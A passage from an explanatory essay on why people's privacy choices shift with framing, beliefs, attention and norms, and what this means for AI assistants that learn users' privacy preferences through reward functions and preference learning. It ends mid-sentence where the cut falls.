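Both gambles are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer gamble, 87% then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit this finding, but reproduced it.

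Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced only 10% of these reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on another, to circular rankings. In the other 90%, people ranked the options differently when choosing than when pricing. Slovic explains this by compatibility, meaning that people who set a price in dollars give more weight to the dollars they could win. When the prizes were not cash but things like cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Tomaino and colleagues also used compatibility to explain the cash prices people put on their data.

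Acquisti and colleagues apply the idea to privacy. They argue that uncertain people rely on cues, and that companies that know which cues work can steer them. If so, framing should matter most where people have the least experience of the consequences. The gift-card experiment fits this well, since few shoppers have probably ever put a price on an anonymous purchase.

Other evidence is ambiguous. Acquisti and colleagues describe households in Helsinki where researchers installed monitoring equipment. At first the families changed how they talked and dressed at home. But after someone had accidentally walked naked into the kitchen in front of the sensors, that person worried less about doing it again. They may have used their past behaviour as a cue, but they had also learned that nothing bad happened, which is a change in belief.

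The regularities are harder to explain if preferences are constructed. Tan and colleagues found the same average ranking of items in every group, and most of Lee and Weber's participants made choices that fitted a single utility function. Slovic could reply that people who use the same method on the same kind of question will keep getting the same answer, and that he only claims preferences are *often* constructed. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which cues will matter.

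### Masking: a stable taste that people avoid consulting

People might have stable privacy preferences that have little influence on what they do. One proposed reason is *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effects. For example, someone might share data to get a discount today, even though any harm may come years later. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) groups present bias with framing effects, inertia and manipulative design. He uses the term "behavior distortion argument" for the view that such influences make behaviour a poor guide to what people want.

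Svirsky tested whether avoiding information can also hide people's privacy preferences. In May 2018 he recruited workers on Mechanical Turk for a short survey about their health and finances. They could answer anonymously or log in with Facebook, which would show him their public profile and email address. Some workers saw that they would get a bonus of 2 cents for answering anonymously or 52 cents for logging in. Others saw the two bonuses but not which one required the login. They could find out immediately with a free click, and they knew there was an even chance that it was the larger one.

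Among workers who had to give up privacy to get the larger bonus, 67% refused the extra 50 cents when the trade was explicit, but only 40% kept their profile private when the settings were hidden. With hidden settings, 56% did not click to see them. Those who clicked mostly kept their privacy, so the difference comes almost entirely from those who didn't. If the workers in the two conditions were alike, about half of those who didn't click would have refused the explicit offer.

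The effort of clicking is an unlikely reason. Half the time, a click would show that the larger bonus was harmless, and it would change nothing. The other half, it would let a worker who values privacy at *v* dollars keep that instead of taking 50 cents. The average gain from clicking is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v - 0.50)$$

A third group of workers said whether they would log in at each of ten prices. The median worker wanted about $4, which makes a click worth $1.75, more than the $1.12 the typical worker earned for the whole task. Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, also reports placebo tests in which people chose between two money bonuses and did not behave this way.

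Svirsky adapted the design from an experiment on generosity. Most people in that experiment preferred $5 each for themselves and a partner to $6 for themselves and $1 for the partner. When they had to click to see what the partner would get, many took the $6 without looking. The usual interpretation is that ignorance lets people act selfishly and still think well of themselves. But *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2022) compared this setup with a control condition that removed concerns about self-image, using 6,421 participants, and found that those concerns account for less than half of the avoidance usually attributed to them. Some of Svirsky's workers may also have had other reasons for not clicking, such as inattention. When he excluded those who failed a comprehension check, the gap was 21 points instead of 26.

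Preference construction could also explain this result. Merely mentioning privacy can make people more guarded, so the words "low privacy" next to a bonus may have created a concern the workers would not otherwise have had. Svirsky's placebo tests do not rule this out. A useful follow-up would be to show the people who chose blindly what they had given up, and let them undo it for 50 cents. Someone with a hidden but stable taste for privacy should accept.

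Svirsky had also run the experiment three times earlier that year. By chance, the first round came shortly before the news that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from nearly 90 million Facebook accounts. The firm had gathered much of the data by paying Mechanical Turk workers to share their profiles, which is very close to what Svirsky was asking participants to do.

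| Round in 2018 | Kept profile private, explicit trade | Kept profile private, hidden settings |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February, before the news | 67% | 40% |
| 29 March, 11 days after it | 64% | 58% |
| 9 May | 63% | 46% |

The scandal seems to have led more people to look at the privacy settings, but not to have made those who looked more protective. This fits masking well. It fits an explanation based on beliefs less well, because news of misused Facebook profiles should have led more people to refuse the explicit offer, though some workers may have concluded that Facebook would now be more careful. Each round used new participants, so the results don't show that any individual changed. The effect on the group with hidden settings is also no longer statistically significant when Svirsky excludes inattentive workers.

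A more general difficulty for masking is that its supporters have to say which choice shows the real taste. They could reasonably pick Svirsky's explicit offer, since the workers could see everything at stake. The gift-card experiment has no equivalent, because shoppers in every group knew what both cards offered and there is no more reason to treat one starting card as unbiased than the other.

In Svirsky's third group, about 31% would log in for 50 cents and 42% refused even $5, with few in between. This resembles the U-shaped valuations in the hypothetical gift-card surveys, but these workers knew that one of their choices would count. A small bias should not easily change the choices of people at either extreme. Yet many of them must have changed their choice when the settings were hidden, because only 40% kept their privacy then, compared with the 42% who would refuse $5, and that 40%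 presumably includes some people with lower prices.

### Beliefs: a stable taste and an uncertain risk

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, argues in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that people who give up data for small rewards may be responding sensibly to a risk they can't measure. He starts from an argument about delayed payments. Suppose a lender thinks a borrower's yearly chance of bankruptcy is either 0 or 50%, with both equally likely. The borrower then has a 75% chance of avoiding bankruptcy in the first year. If that happens, the lender has more reason to think the borrower is safe, so the chance of avoiding bankruptcy in the second year rises to 83%.

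This lender would rather have $100 today than $130 in a year, which is worth only $97.50 on average. But the lender would also rather have $130 in two years, worth $81.25 on average, than $100 in one year, worth $75. An observer might think the lender was impulsive about today and patient about the future, although the lender's taste for money never changed. Uncertainty can therefore produce choices that look like present bias.

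The argument is weaker for privacy because being unsure of a risk does not make it smaller. Someone who thinks the chance of a leak this year is equally likely to be 0 or 50% should worry as much as someone who knows it is 25%. Cofone adds that people give vague harms less weight than definite ones, which is plausible but sounds more like a bias than a rational response.

Cofone ran an experiment to try to separate temptation from uncertainty. People who know they are easily tempted should pay to commit themselves early, while people who are uncertain should pay to keep their options open until they learn more. After a short survey about coffee, 357 Americans chose between a $5 Starbucks voucher and a $7 one that required them to let Cofone publish their name and favourite drink on a website. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the site. Waiting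 cost one group $1, and deciding immediately cost another group $1.

| Group | Private voucher now | Voucher with publication now | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone compares the 14% who paid to wait with the 10% who paid to commit to privacy, but he relies more on the rise in waiting from 22% to 61%. He concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, so uncertainty must be the main cause of their behaviour.

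The design does not support this conclusion. When deciding immediately cost $1, anyone who already knew which voucher they wanted could get an extra dollar by waiting. We would expect the jump to 61% if people simply wanted the dollar, however they felt about flexibility. The charge for waiting could not have had as large an effect, since only 22% waited when it was free. The comparison between 14% and 10% avoids this problem, but those figures represent 17 and 12 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

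It is also hard to explain why 29% immediately took the publication voucher for $6 when they could have had $7 by waiting. They were not protecting their privacy or keeping their options open. Perhaps they wanted to be finished, in which case some of the 10% who took the private voucher may have wanted the same. Temptation had little chance to affect the choices, because even the people who waited chose a week before the vouchers arrived. Parts of the article's appendix also mention vouchers of $6 and $9, which does not match the amounts in its description of the experiment.

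There is better evidence that beliefs affect privacy choices. Solove cites a survey by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly thought that a website with a privacy policy would not share their data with other companies. He also cites Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban, who found that when people with moderate views on privacy learned how little the law protected them, their choices moved closer to those of the strictest group. They had been relying on protections that didn't exist, so their choices could change without any change in their preferences.

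Lin measured taste and expected consequences separately. In Lin's model, a person shares an item of data if

$$P > c + L$$

where *P* is the payment for sharing, *c* is the person's taste for keeping the item private, and *L* is the money they expect to lose because of what it reveals. A careful driver might have a negative *L* for driving records, because sharing them could bring cheaper insurance, but still have a high *c*.

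The 2,583 people in Lin's cleaned sample first completed a market research survey. They then learned that a smartwatch company wanted their answers, and ticked the ones they were willing to share. Each shared answer raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. For some participants, the reward did not depend on the content of their answers. For others, it was higher if the shared answers suggested they had a high income or planned to buy a digital device. Choices in the first group reflect only *c*, so the difference between the groups measures *L*.

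| Item | Mean taste for keeping it private | Exceeded by the top 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | $0.14 | $2.19 |
| Income | $1.87 | $3.82 |
| Plans to buy a device | $1.83 | $5.08 |
| Children | $2.37 | $4.31 |

Participants valued their whole demographic profile at $10.34 on average, but the top 2.5% valued theirs at more than $29.72. The distribution has a long upper tail, so a system can learn little from the average about someone who cares a great deal. The participants' taste for privacy also doesn't seem to come from fear of financial loss, since the company was new to them and described a single harmless use for the data. Still, some may have worried about consequences that nobody mentioned.

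Expected consequences mattered too, at least for purchase plans. When the reward depended on whether people planned to buy a device, those who did were more willing to reveal their plans, and those who didn't were less willing. There was no clear difference for income. Lin concludes that people's beliefs about the reward were accurate on average, but the estimates are very imprecise. The true effect of moving up one income level was 2 percentage points, and the results are compatible with people believing it was anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 points.

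These results support a distinction between taste and belief, but they don't show that taste is stable. Lin measured each person only once. The dollar figures in the table come from people who saw a form with every box empty, so they describe taste only under that framing. Lin estimated a separate model for people who saw the boxes already ticked.

Beliefs about risk cannot easily explain framing effects such as the one in the gift-card experiment. Shoppers would need to have inferred something about the risk from the card they started with, and it is hard to see what that could be.

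### Norms: different settings, different answers

Solove responds to the privacy paradox by arguing that a general attitude to privacy is different from a decision about one particular risk. He discusses a German experiment by Alastair Beresford and colleagues, in which people bought DVDs from one of two online shops that were otherwise identical. One charged a euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone bought from the cheaper shop, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

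Solove argues that this shows what people will tell one shop for a euro, but very little about how much they value privacy. A customer who states their income can still expect the shop to keep the figure secure and not pass it on. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains such expectations more fully, and implies that people's privacy choices should change with the recipient and the purpose. Consistent with this, the Vermont students were more comfortable sharing with some recipients than with others.

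Norms may also affect privacy choices by shaping what people believe companies do. Solove describes a study in which Kirsten Martin found that people read their own expectations into a privacy notice and thought it more protective than it was. They seem to have assumed that companies behave as they should. Someone who assumes this would disclose too much to a company that broke the norms, and would change their behaviour on finding out.

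The explanation fails when the setting stays the same but people's answers change. For example, all five of Nissenbaum's parameters were identical for shoppers who started with different gift cards. Bernheim and Rangel object that an explanation that counts every cue can fit any choice, so it can't predict which one people will make. Their objection would apply if a website's appearance counted as part of its setting, so that a page with a cartoon devil invited the kind of talk people have with a stranger on a plane. Norms also do little to explain why, in the same setting, some of Svirsky's workers would sell their profile for 50 cents and others would not sell it for $5.

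Solove also describes preferences as malleable and easily distorted, and says the distortion argument clearly refutes the view that behaviour reveals how much people value privacy. He mainly objects to using people's small trades to justify weak privacy law. He may well be right, but an assistant still has to predict those trades.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Existing experiments mostly vary one thing at a time and test each person once. A better test would follow the same people through many real offers for the same kinds of data. Half would start with private data they could sell, and half with shared data they could pay to make private. The researchers would state exactly what the recipient would do with the data and how likely a leak was, ask participants for their own estimate of the risk, and make everyone read the terms before choosing. They would also vary the recipient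 and let people see the results of their earlier choices and reverse those choices. At the end, both groups would answer the same questions in the same format.

If beliefs explain the shifts, the gap between the groups should close once their estimates of the risk agree. If biases or avoidance are hiding a stable preference, practice should lead both groups to the same answers. If people construct their preferences, practice may make each person consistent, but those who began with private data should still value privacy more than those who didn't. If norms explain the shifts, choices should depend on who receives the data even when the stated risk is the same, and should depend little on whether the data began as private.

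Research on gambles shows why the two starting points are necessary. Slovic reports that preference reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants might have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they might have settled on any consistent rule that avoided the penalties. We can't tell which from their consistency alone. Privacy harms can also take years to appear, so people who learn from quick feedback in an experiment may not behave like people who never find out what happened to their data.

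The reasons privacy choices shift may well differ between decisions. Most people have given out a phone number often enough to have a view about it, but few have ever had to put a value on three hours of their location records.

### What a learning system would need to store

If beliefs explain the shifts, a system needs to model those beliefs. Suppose Priya would pay $20 to avoid a leak of her phone number, and thinks a restaurant has a 10% chance of leaking it. Sharing costs her $2 on average, so she accepts a $3 discount. After reading about a breach, she raises her estimate to 25%, which makes the average cost $5, and she refuses the same discount. Her refusal would contradict what a system had learned if it stored only "Priya shares her number for $3". A system that stored how much she minds a leak separately from how likely she thinks one is would need to update only the second, and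 could tell her if her estimate was wrong. But her choices alone don't reveal the two numbers, since she would also have accepted the discount if she had put the harm at $40 and the chance at 5%. The same problem makes it difficult in general to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

If norms explain the shifts, the system needs to record the recipient, purpose and conditions of each request, and it can learn a good deal from other people in the same society. If people have stable preferences but avoid looking at what they would give up, the system needs to record what they could see when they chose. A system trained only on the choices people made when Svirsky hid the privacy settings would predict that most people will give up their profile for 50 cents, even though most people who can see the trade refuse it.

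Constructed preferences, which people form as they choose, are the hardest for a system to learn because there may be no stored ranking to find. More data would show how Priya answers on each kind of page, but not what she would want when an assistant answers for her without a page.

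## Can a privacy preference be recovered from behaviour?

An assistant that learns from someone's choices has to observe them, and a person who values privacy may care about being observed. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) shows that, without strong assumptions, an observer can learn nothing about such a person's preferences from their choices. Economists would say the preferences lack *identifiability*, meaning that no amount of data on the person's choices would single out one preference as the true one.

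Their example is Alice, who reads political blogs and knows that a company or government agency is recording which ones. If she picks blog *a* when *b* and *c* are also available, the observer will conclude that she prefers *a* to both. She may like *a* best but read *b* because she would rather the observer believe she prefers *b*.

### Preferences over what a choice reveals

Ordinary theory has Alice rank the blogs. Cummings and colleagues have her rank pairs (*x*, *B*), where *x* is the blog she reads and *B* is the set of comparisons that her choice reveals. If she picks *x* from a menu *A*, then

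$$B = \{\,x \text{ over } y \;:\; y \in A,\; y \neq x\,\}$$

They assume that if two pairs contain the same blog, and one reveals everything the other does and more, she prefers the pair that reveals less. Their Proposition 1 is that any choices fit some preference of this kind, as long as she always picks the same thing from the same menu.

Suppose Alice picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. These choices are intransitive, so they are inconsistent with ordinary theory but consistent with the privacy-aware model.

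| Menu | What Alice chose | What she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | read *a*, reveal "*a* over *b*" | read *b*, reveal "*b* over *a*" |
| *b*, *c* | read *b*, reveal "*b* over *c*" | read *c*, reveal "*c* over *b*" |
| *a*, *c* | read *c*, reveal "*c* over *a*" | read *a*, reveal "*a* over *c*" |

The table contains six different outcomes, because reading *a* and revealing that she prefers it to *b* differs from reading *a* and revealing that she prefers it to *c*. A ranking can therefore put all three outcomes she chose above all three she rejected. The same holds for larger menus, since each outcome shows which menu it came from and so can't be chosen from one menu and rejected from another. Her wish to reveal less can't create a contradiction either, because every option on a menu reveals the same number of comparisons.

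Proposition 2 adds the assumption that Alice has a definite ranking of the blogs themselves, which she would follow if her choice didn't affect what the observer learned. Even with this assumption, any choices she makes are consistent with any ranking. The ranking applies only when two options reveal the same information, and in this model different blogs always reveal different information. Her three choices are therefore as consistent with liking *c* best as with liking *a* best. They also don't help predict her next choice from a new menu, since the model allows every pattern of choices.

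An observer might infer from a circular record that Alice has something to hide, and she may want to avoid that. Cummings and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for people who care what their choices reveal about their wish for privacy, and at every further level of the same reasoning.

### A penalty for each comparison

To make inference possible, Cummings and colleagues propose a more specific model, in which Alice picks the *x* from menu *A* with the highest value of

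$$u(x) - \sum_{y \in A,\; y \neq x} v(x, y)$$

Here *u*(*x*) is how much she likes the blog, and *v*(*x*, *y*) is the penalty for revealing that she prefers *x* to *y*. This additive model can still produce the cycle, for example if *u* is 3 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 1 for *c*, and the penalty is 1 for every revelation except "*a* over *c*", for which it is 4.

| Menu | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
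| *a*, *b* | *a*: 3 − 1 = 2; *b*: 2 − 1 = 1 | *a* |
| *b*, *c* | *b*: 2 − 1 = 1; *c*: 1 − 1 = 0 | *b* |
| *a*, *c* | *a*: 3 − 4 = −1; *c*: 1 − 1 = 0 | *c* |

When all three blogs are available, *a* scores −2, *b* scores 0 and *c* scores −1, so she reads *b* even though she likes *a* best.

The additive model fits any set of choices between two options, because each penalty then affects only one menu and can take whatever value the choice requires. An observer can refute it only by adding options. Imagine that a fourth blog, *d*, reverses each of Alice's choices:

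| Choice without *d* | Choice with *d* added | What the model requires |
|---|---|---|
| *a* from *a*, *b* | *b* | *v*(*a*, *d*) > *v*(*b*, *d*) |
| *b* from *b*, *c* | *c* | *v*(*b*, *d*) > *v*(*c*, *d*) |
| *c* from *a*, *c* | *a* | *v*(*c*, *d*) > *v*(*a*, *d*) |

Adding *d* lowers the score of *a* by *v*(*a*, *d*) and the score of *b* by *v*(*b*, *d*), and changes nothing else about them. If Alice then switches from *a* to *b*, her penalty for revealing "*a* over *d*" must be larger than her penalty for revealing "*b* over *d*". The three requirements are circular, so no penalties can satisfy them all, and these six choices rule the model out. Most permission requests offer only two options, share or withhold, so they cannot provide such evidence.

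### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about privacy from the observer who is learning the preferences. A diner who withholds her phone number usually minds the restaurant having it, but doesn't mind her assistant knowing this. An ordinary utility function can account for her preference by including who receives the number. The theorem matters more if a user suspects that the company behind the assistant reads its logs. If she shares every medical record except those from a psychiatric clinic, the company can probably guess what the missing records contain. She might refuse all requests for medical records to avoid this, and the assistant would then overestimate how much she wants to protect the non-psychiatric ones.

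The theorem also shows only that some privacy preference fits Alice's choices, and that preference may be implausible. An observer who assumes that most revelations matter little to her can rule out many explanations. Cummings and colleagues concede that an appeal to privacy concerns isn't very useful without stronger assumptions, because it can explain anything. Watching people without their knowledge also gets around the theorem, and Cummings and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies and intelligence agencies avoid discussing their monitoring. An assistant could get more informative data this way, but it would have to invade its user's privacy.

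### Wants and mistakes

People make mistakes even when they have nothing to hide from an observer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their biases and oversights. They prove that an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation still couldn't work out the reward function from that alone. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless.

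Suppose a diner books a table on a page with a small, already ticked box that takes $1 off the bill and lets the restaurant pass the diner's phone number to advertisers. The diner leaves it ticked.

| What she wants | How she decides | What an assistant should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| The dollar. She is indifferent to privacy. | She picks the option she likes best. | Leave the box ticked |
| To keep her number from advertisers, which is worth $5 to her | She doesn't notice the box. | Untick it |
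| To keep her number from advertisers, which is worth $5 to her | She always picks the option she likes least. | Untick it |

The last row is implausible, but her behaviour doesn't rule it out. Watching her for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. If she unticks a larger box next month, she may care about privacy and have noticed the box this time, or she may be indifferent and have a habit of unticking large boxes. Svirsky had some evidence about the workers who didn't click to see his privacy settings, but only because he showed the same trade openly to others.

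Armstrong and Mindermann find that a common scientific rule, choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, doesn't help to identify what a person wants. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program for "she wants nothing and acts this way regardless" is barely longer than a program for the behaviour alone, and so is a program for "she wants to do exactly what she does". Every sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which she wants the reverse and always picks the worst option. The program for the opposite needs little more than an added instruction to flip two signs, one for what she wants and one for how she chooses.

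They also conjecture that the sensible explanation must be considerably longer than these absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. This is the weaker part of their case. Human behaviour is complicated too, so a detailed account of a person's wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. The problem of opposites would remain regardless of how long the sensible explanation is.

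Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning system needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They agree less about cases like the shoppers who kept whichever gift card they started with. A designer could ask people which of their choices were mistakes, but people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

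### Wants and beliefs

Behaviour can be ambiguous even when nobody makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand, facing an opponent who has been playing very confidently. She can fold or call, which means matching the bet so that the better hand wins. Calling would be consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

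Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, criticizes the practice using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. Proposers often offer half, and many economists have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski combines two possible goals, one selfish and one strongly fair, with three possible beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six combinations lead to an offer of exactly half, including one in which the proposer is selfish but thinks lower offers are too likely to be rejected.

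For privacy, we can write the expected loss in Lin's model as the chance of a leak, *q*, multiplied by its harm, *h*. A person then shares if

$$P > c + q\,h$$

where *P* is the payment and *c* the taste for privacy. Choices at one restaurant reveal only the total on the right. To separate its parts, researchers need to know or control the risk the person has in mind. Suppose Priya wants at least $1 for her number when she knows a leak is impossible, and at least $3 when she knows its chance is 10%. Her taste is then worth $1, and the extra $2 for a 10% risk puts the harm at $20. If she asks $4 from a restaurant whose risk she has to guess, she must be assuming a 15% chance of a leak. This calculation works only if she believes the stated chances and treats risk in proportion.

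People seem to respond to stated risks. In the survey *I need a better description* (2021), some respondents cared whether the organization collecting their data could see it. Their odds of being willing to share were 63% higher when the researchers described that risk as low rather than high.

People's choices can also depend on how precisely they know the risk. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, 610 participants could use an AI system to personalize a shopping task, which raised their immediate pay but might cost them money later. For some, the later cost came from a leak of their data to a pricing algorithm, and for others from a random surcharge of the same size, so any difference between the groups should reflect a dislike of the leak itself. When participants knew that the chance of the cost was 30%, about half of each group used the AI. When they knew only that the chance was between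 10% and 50%, significantly fewer people used it in the leak group than in the surcharge group.

A system would conclude from this behaviour that the people who knew the risk didn't mind leaks and that the others did. The researchers attribute the avoidance to uncertainty, not to privacy preferences alone. Participants may have assumed that a leak was closer to 50% likely and a surcharge closer to 10%. If so, the difference came from their beliefs, and their preferences could have been the same.

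Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities, or for a range if they are unsure. But the researcher has to ask about the beliefs that affect the choice. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), participants could choose privacy to avoid a personalized price. Surprisingly, those who expected higher personalized prices were less likely to do so, possibly because their choices depended on the price they expected anonymous buyers to pay. A researcher who modelled only their beliefs about personalized prices would have misread their choices.

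Lin also knew the answers that people refused to share. People with higher incomes stood to gain more by revealing their income, but were more likely to withhold it. An observer who assumed that people hide only what would hurt them would have misjudged both their incomes and their reasons.

It may also be possible to infer wants and mistaken beliefs together. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid reappears on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learning system that assumes her beliefs are correct will conclude that she values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by the rewards in it plus her own estimate of what will follow:

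$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum covers each state *s* and action *a* in the clip, and *V* is her estimate of the final state's value. They prove that fitting both parts recovers her goals, *r*, even if *V* is wrong. The proof assumes that some reward function describes her preferences over complete futures, and that she imagines every clip continuing under the same rules. A privacy version might ask people to compare stories that stop just after someone shares a number with stories that continue until it leaks. Choices between the shorter stories would depend on how likely people think a leak is, and the longer stories would help show how much they mind one.

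### Comparing choices under different frames

Researchers can learn about mistakes by showing the same choice in different frames. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use an invented example in which 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. They make four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what people want.
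- The two groups of customers are comparable.
- The default never pushes anyone towards the other option.
- People who would choose the same thing under either default want what they choose.

The 40% who opt in would then share under either default, and the 35% who opt out would withhold under either. The remaining 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40/75) prefer sharing. The percentage of all customers who prefer sharing must be between 40% and 65%, depending on what the default-followers want. If the default can lead some people to choose its opposite, the range widens to between 5% and 100%.

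The gift-card experiment allows the same calculation. Of the women who started with the identified card, 9.7% switched to the anonymous one, and 47.9% of those who started with the anonymous card made the opposite switch. Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, about 58% would have chosen the same card whichever one they started with, and only 17% of those preferred anonymity. Among all the women, the share who preferred anonymity could be anywhere from 9.7% to 52.1%.

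Assuming that default-followers want the same things as everyone else is risky. In the pension data that Goldin and Reck analyse, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. The method also fails if a bias affects people however the choice is framed, because they may then make the same mistake consistently. If people form their preferences as they choose, default-followers may have no prior preference to recover.

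The percentages also don't show which customers simply follow the default. An assistant could show one person both versions of a request, but seeing the first might affect their answer to the second.

### Assuming a model of the errors

A more ambitious approach is to specify in advance what kinds of mistakes people make, then infer their mistakes and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for imaginary people choosing where to eat. Its model allows for random noise, false beliefs and temptation by immediate rewards. Someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model gives each explanation a probability.

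In another case, a person eats doughnuts on two days out of three, but on the third takes the long route to the café. The model assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café, while a version without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people which she preferred, 54% chose the café. This isn't clearly different from an even split, so it only weakly supports the model. Using human judges as the standard also brings in the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

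The same approach can be applied to the diner who left the box ticked. Suppose an assistant initially thinks it equally likely that she is indifferent to privacy and that she cares about it. If she is indifferent, she always leaves the box ticked to get the dollar. If she cares, she leaves it ticked only when she fails to notice it, which happens with probability *m*. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{left ticked}) = \frac{m}{1 + m}$$

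If people miss such boxes 10% of the time, the chance that she cares falls to 9%. If they miss them 60% of the time, it falls only to 38%. If she left the box ticked on five pages, the chance would fall to 7%, provided she had a separate 60% chance of missing each box. But if 60% of people never notice boxes of that size and the rest always do, it would stay at 38% however many pages she saw. The assistant would therefore need to know both how often people miss the box and whether the same people keep missing it.

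A large, unavoidable question about advertisers would remove most of the doubt about whether she had noticed. But if she refused, the assistant still couldn't be sure whether she had always cared about privacy or had become more guarded because it was mentioned, as people did in Marreiros and colleagues' experiment.

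## What happens when a fixed reward function is fitted to shifting choices?

An engineer may decide to live with these doubts, fit one reward function to all the choices on record, and see how well it predicts. The gift-card data are simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose anonymity is worth *v* dollars to every shopper. The anonymous card is then worth 10 + *v* and the identified card 12, so the logit choice model gives

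$$P(\text{anonymous}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (v - 2)}}$$

Here *β* is the shoppers' sensitivity to money. The next table uses *β* = 1, so each dollar counts as one unit of utility, and rounds the shares of shoppers who chose anonymity.

| Choices used | Share choosing anonymity | Implied value of anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who started with the anonymous card | 50% | $2.00 |
| Shoppers who started with the identified card | 10% | −$0.20 |
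| Both groups, in equal numbers | 30% | $1.15 |

The exact counts give $2.08, −$0.23 and $1.26. The negative figure probably means that shoppers cared little whether their names were linked to their purchases and kept the card they had. Taken literally, it would mean that they would pay to have their names linked, which is hard to believe.

The sensitivity of 1 is an assumption. In both groups the identified card held exactly $2 more, so the data can't separate how much shoppers valued anonymity from how strongly they responded to money. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the second group's value falls to −$2.39 and the pooled value to $0.31. At a sensitivity of 2, they rise to $0.90 and $1.58. The first group's value stays at $2 because an even split means indifference at any sensitivity. The control group, where the anonymous card held $2 more, allows a rough check. Combining its choices with those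 of the free-choice groups gives a sensitivity of about 0.9, but that estimate depends on the 4% who took the identified card, which was worse in both respects, and they may have misread the offer.

The pooled model predicts that 30% of each group will choose anonymity, which is 20 percentage points too low for one group and 20 too high for the other. The usual way of checking a model would miss this error. If the engineer set aside a random tenth of the shoppers and tested the model on them, about 30% would choose anonymity, as predicted.

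The pooled value also depends on how often each starting card appears in the data. The model would estimate the value of anonymity at $1.68 if 80% of the shoppers had started with the anonymous card, and at $0.48 if 20% had. A company could therefore change the value its assistant learns, without changing what anyone wants, by changing which page it shows most often.

### Adding the frame to the model

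The obvious repair is to record the starting card and give it its own term:

$$P(\text{anonymous}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta (v - 2) + \gamma f)}}$$

The variable *f* describes the frame and *γ* measures its effect. The model can now predict 50% for one group and 10% for the other. But *v* is the value of anonymity when *f* is zero, and the engineer has to decide which frame counts as zero.

| Frame treated as neutral (*f* = 0) | Value of anonymity | Should an assistant sell the data for $1? |
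|---|---|---|
| Starting with the anonymous card | $2.00 | No |
| Halfway between the two | $0.90 | Yes |
| Starting with the identified card | −$0.20 | Yes |

All three versions make identical predictions about the shoppers, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Acquisti and colleagues ask which valuation is the true one, but conclude only that both can't be. The free-choice groups don't provide a neutral point either. Those women started with neither card, but the same calculation gives $1.68 when the anonymous card came first on the sheet and $0.99 when it came second.

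The women's explanations don't settle it either. Those who took the anonymous card often said they didn't want to be tracked, and those who took the other card mostly said it was worth more. Both reasons are sensible, but the experiment shows that the card they started with helped determine which one applied. A system that learned from these explanations as well as the choices could easily miss the starting card's influence.

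### Hidden context

The starting card is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. Other examples are who is answering, what day of the week it is and what instructions they received. The paper is about preference learning, in which a system fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of options. Chatbot developers commonly do this with the Bradley-Terry model and then train the chatbot to earn a high reward.

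They prove that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

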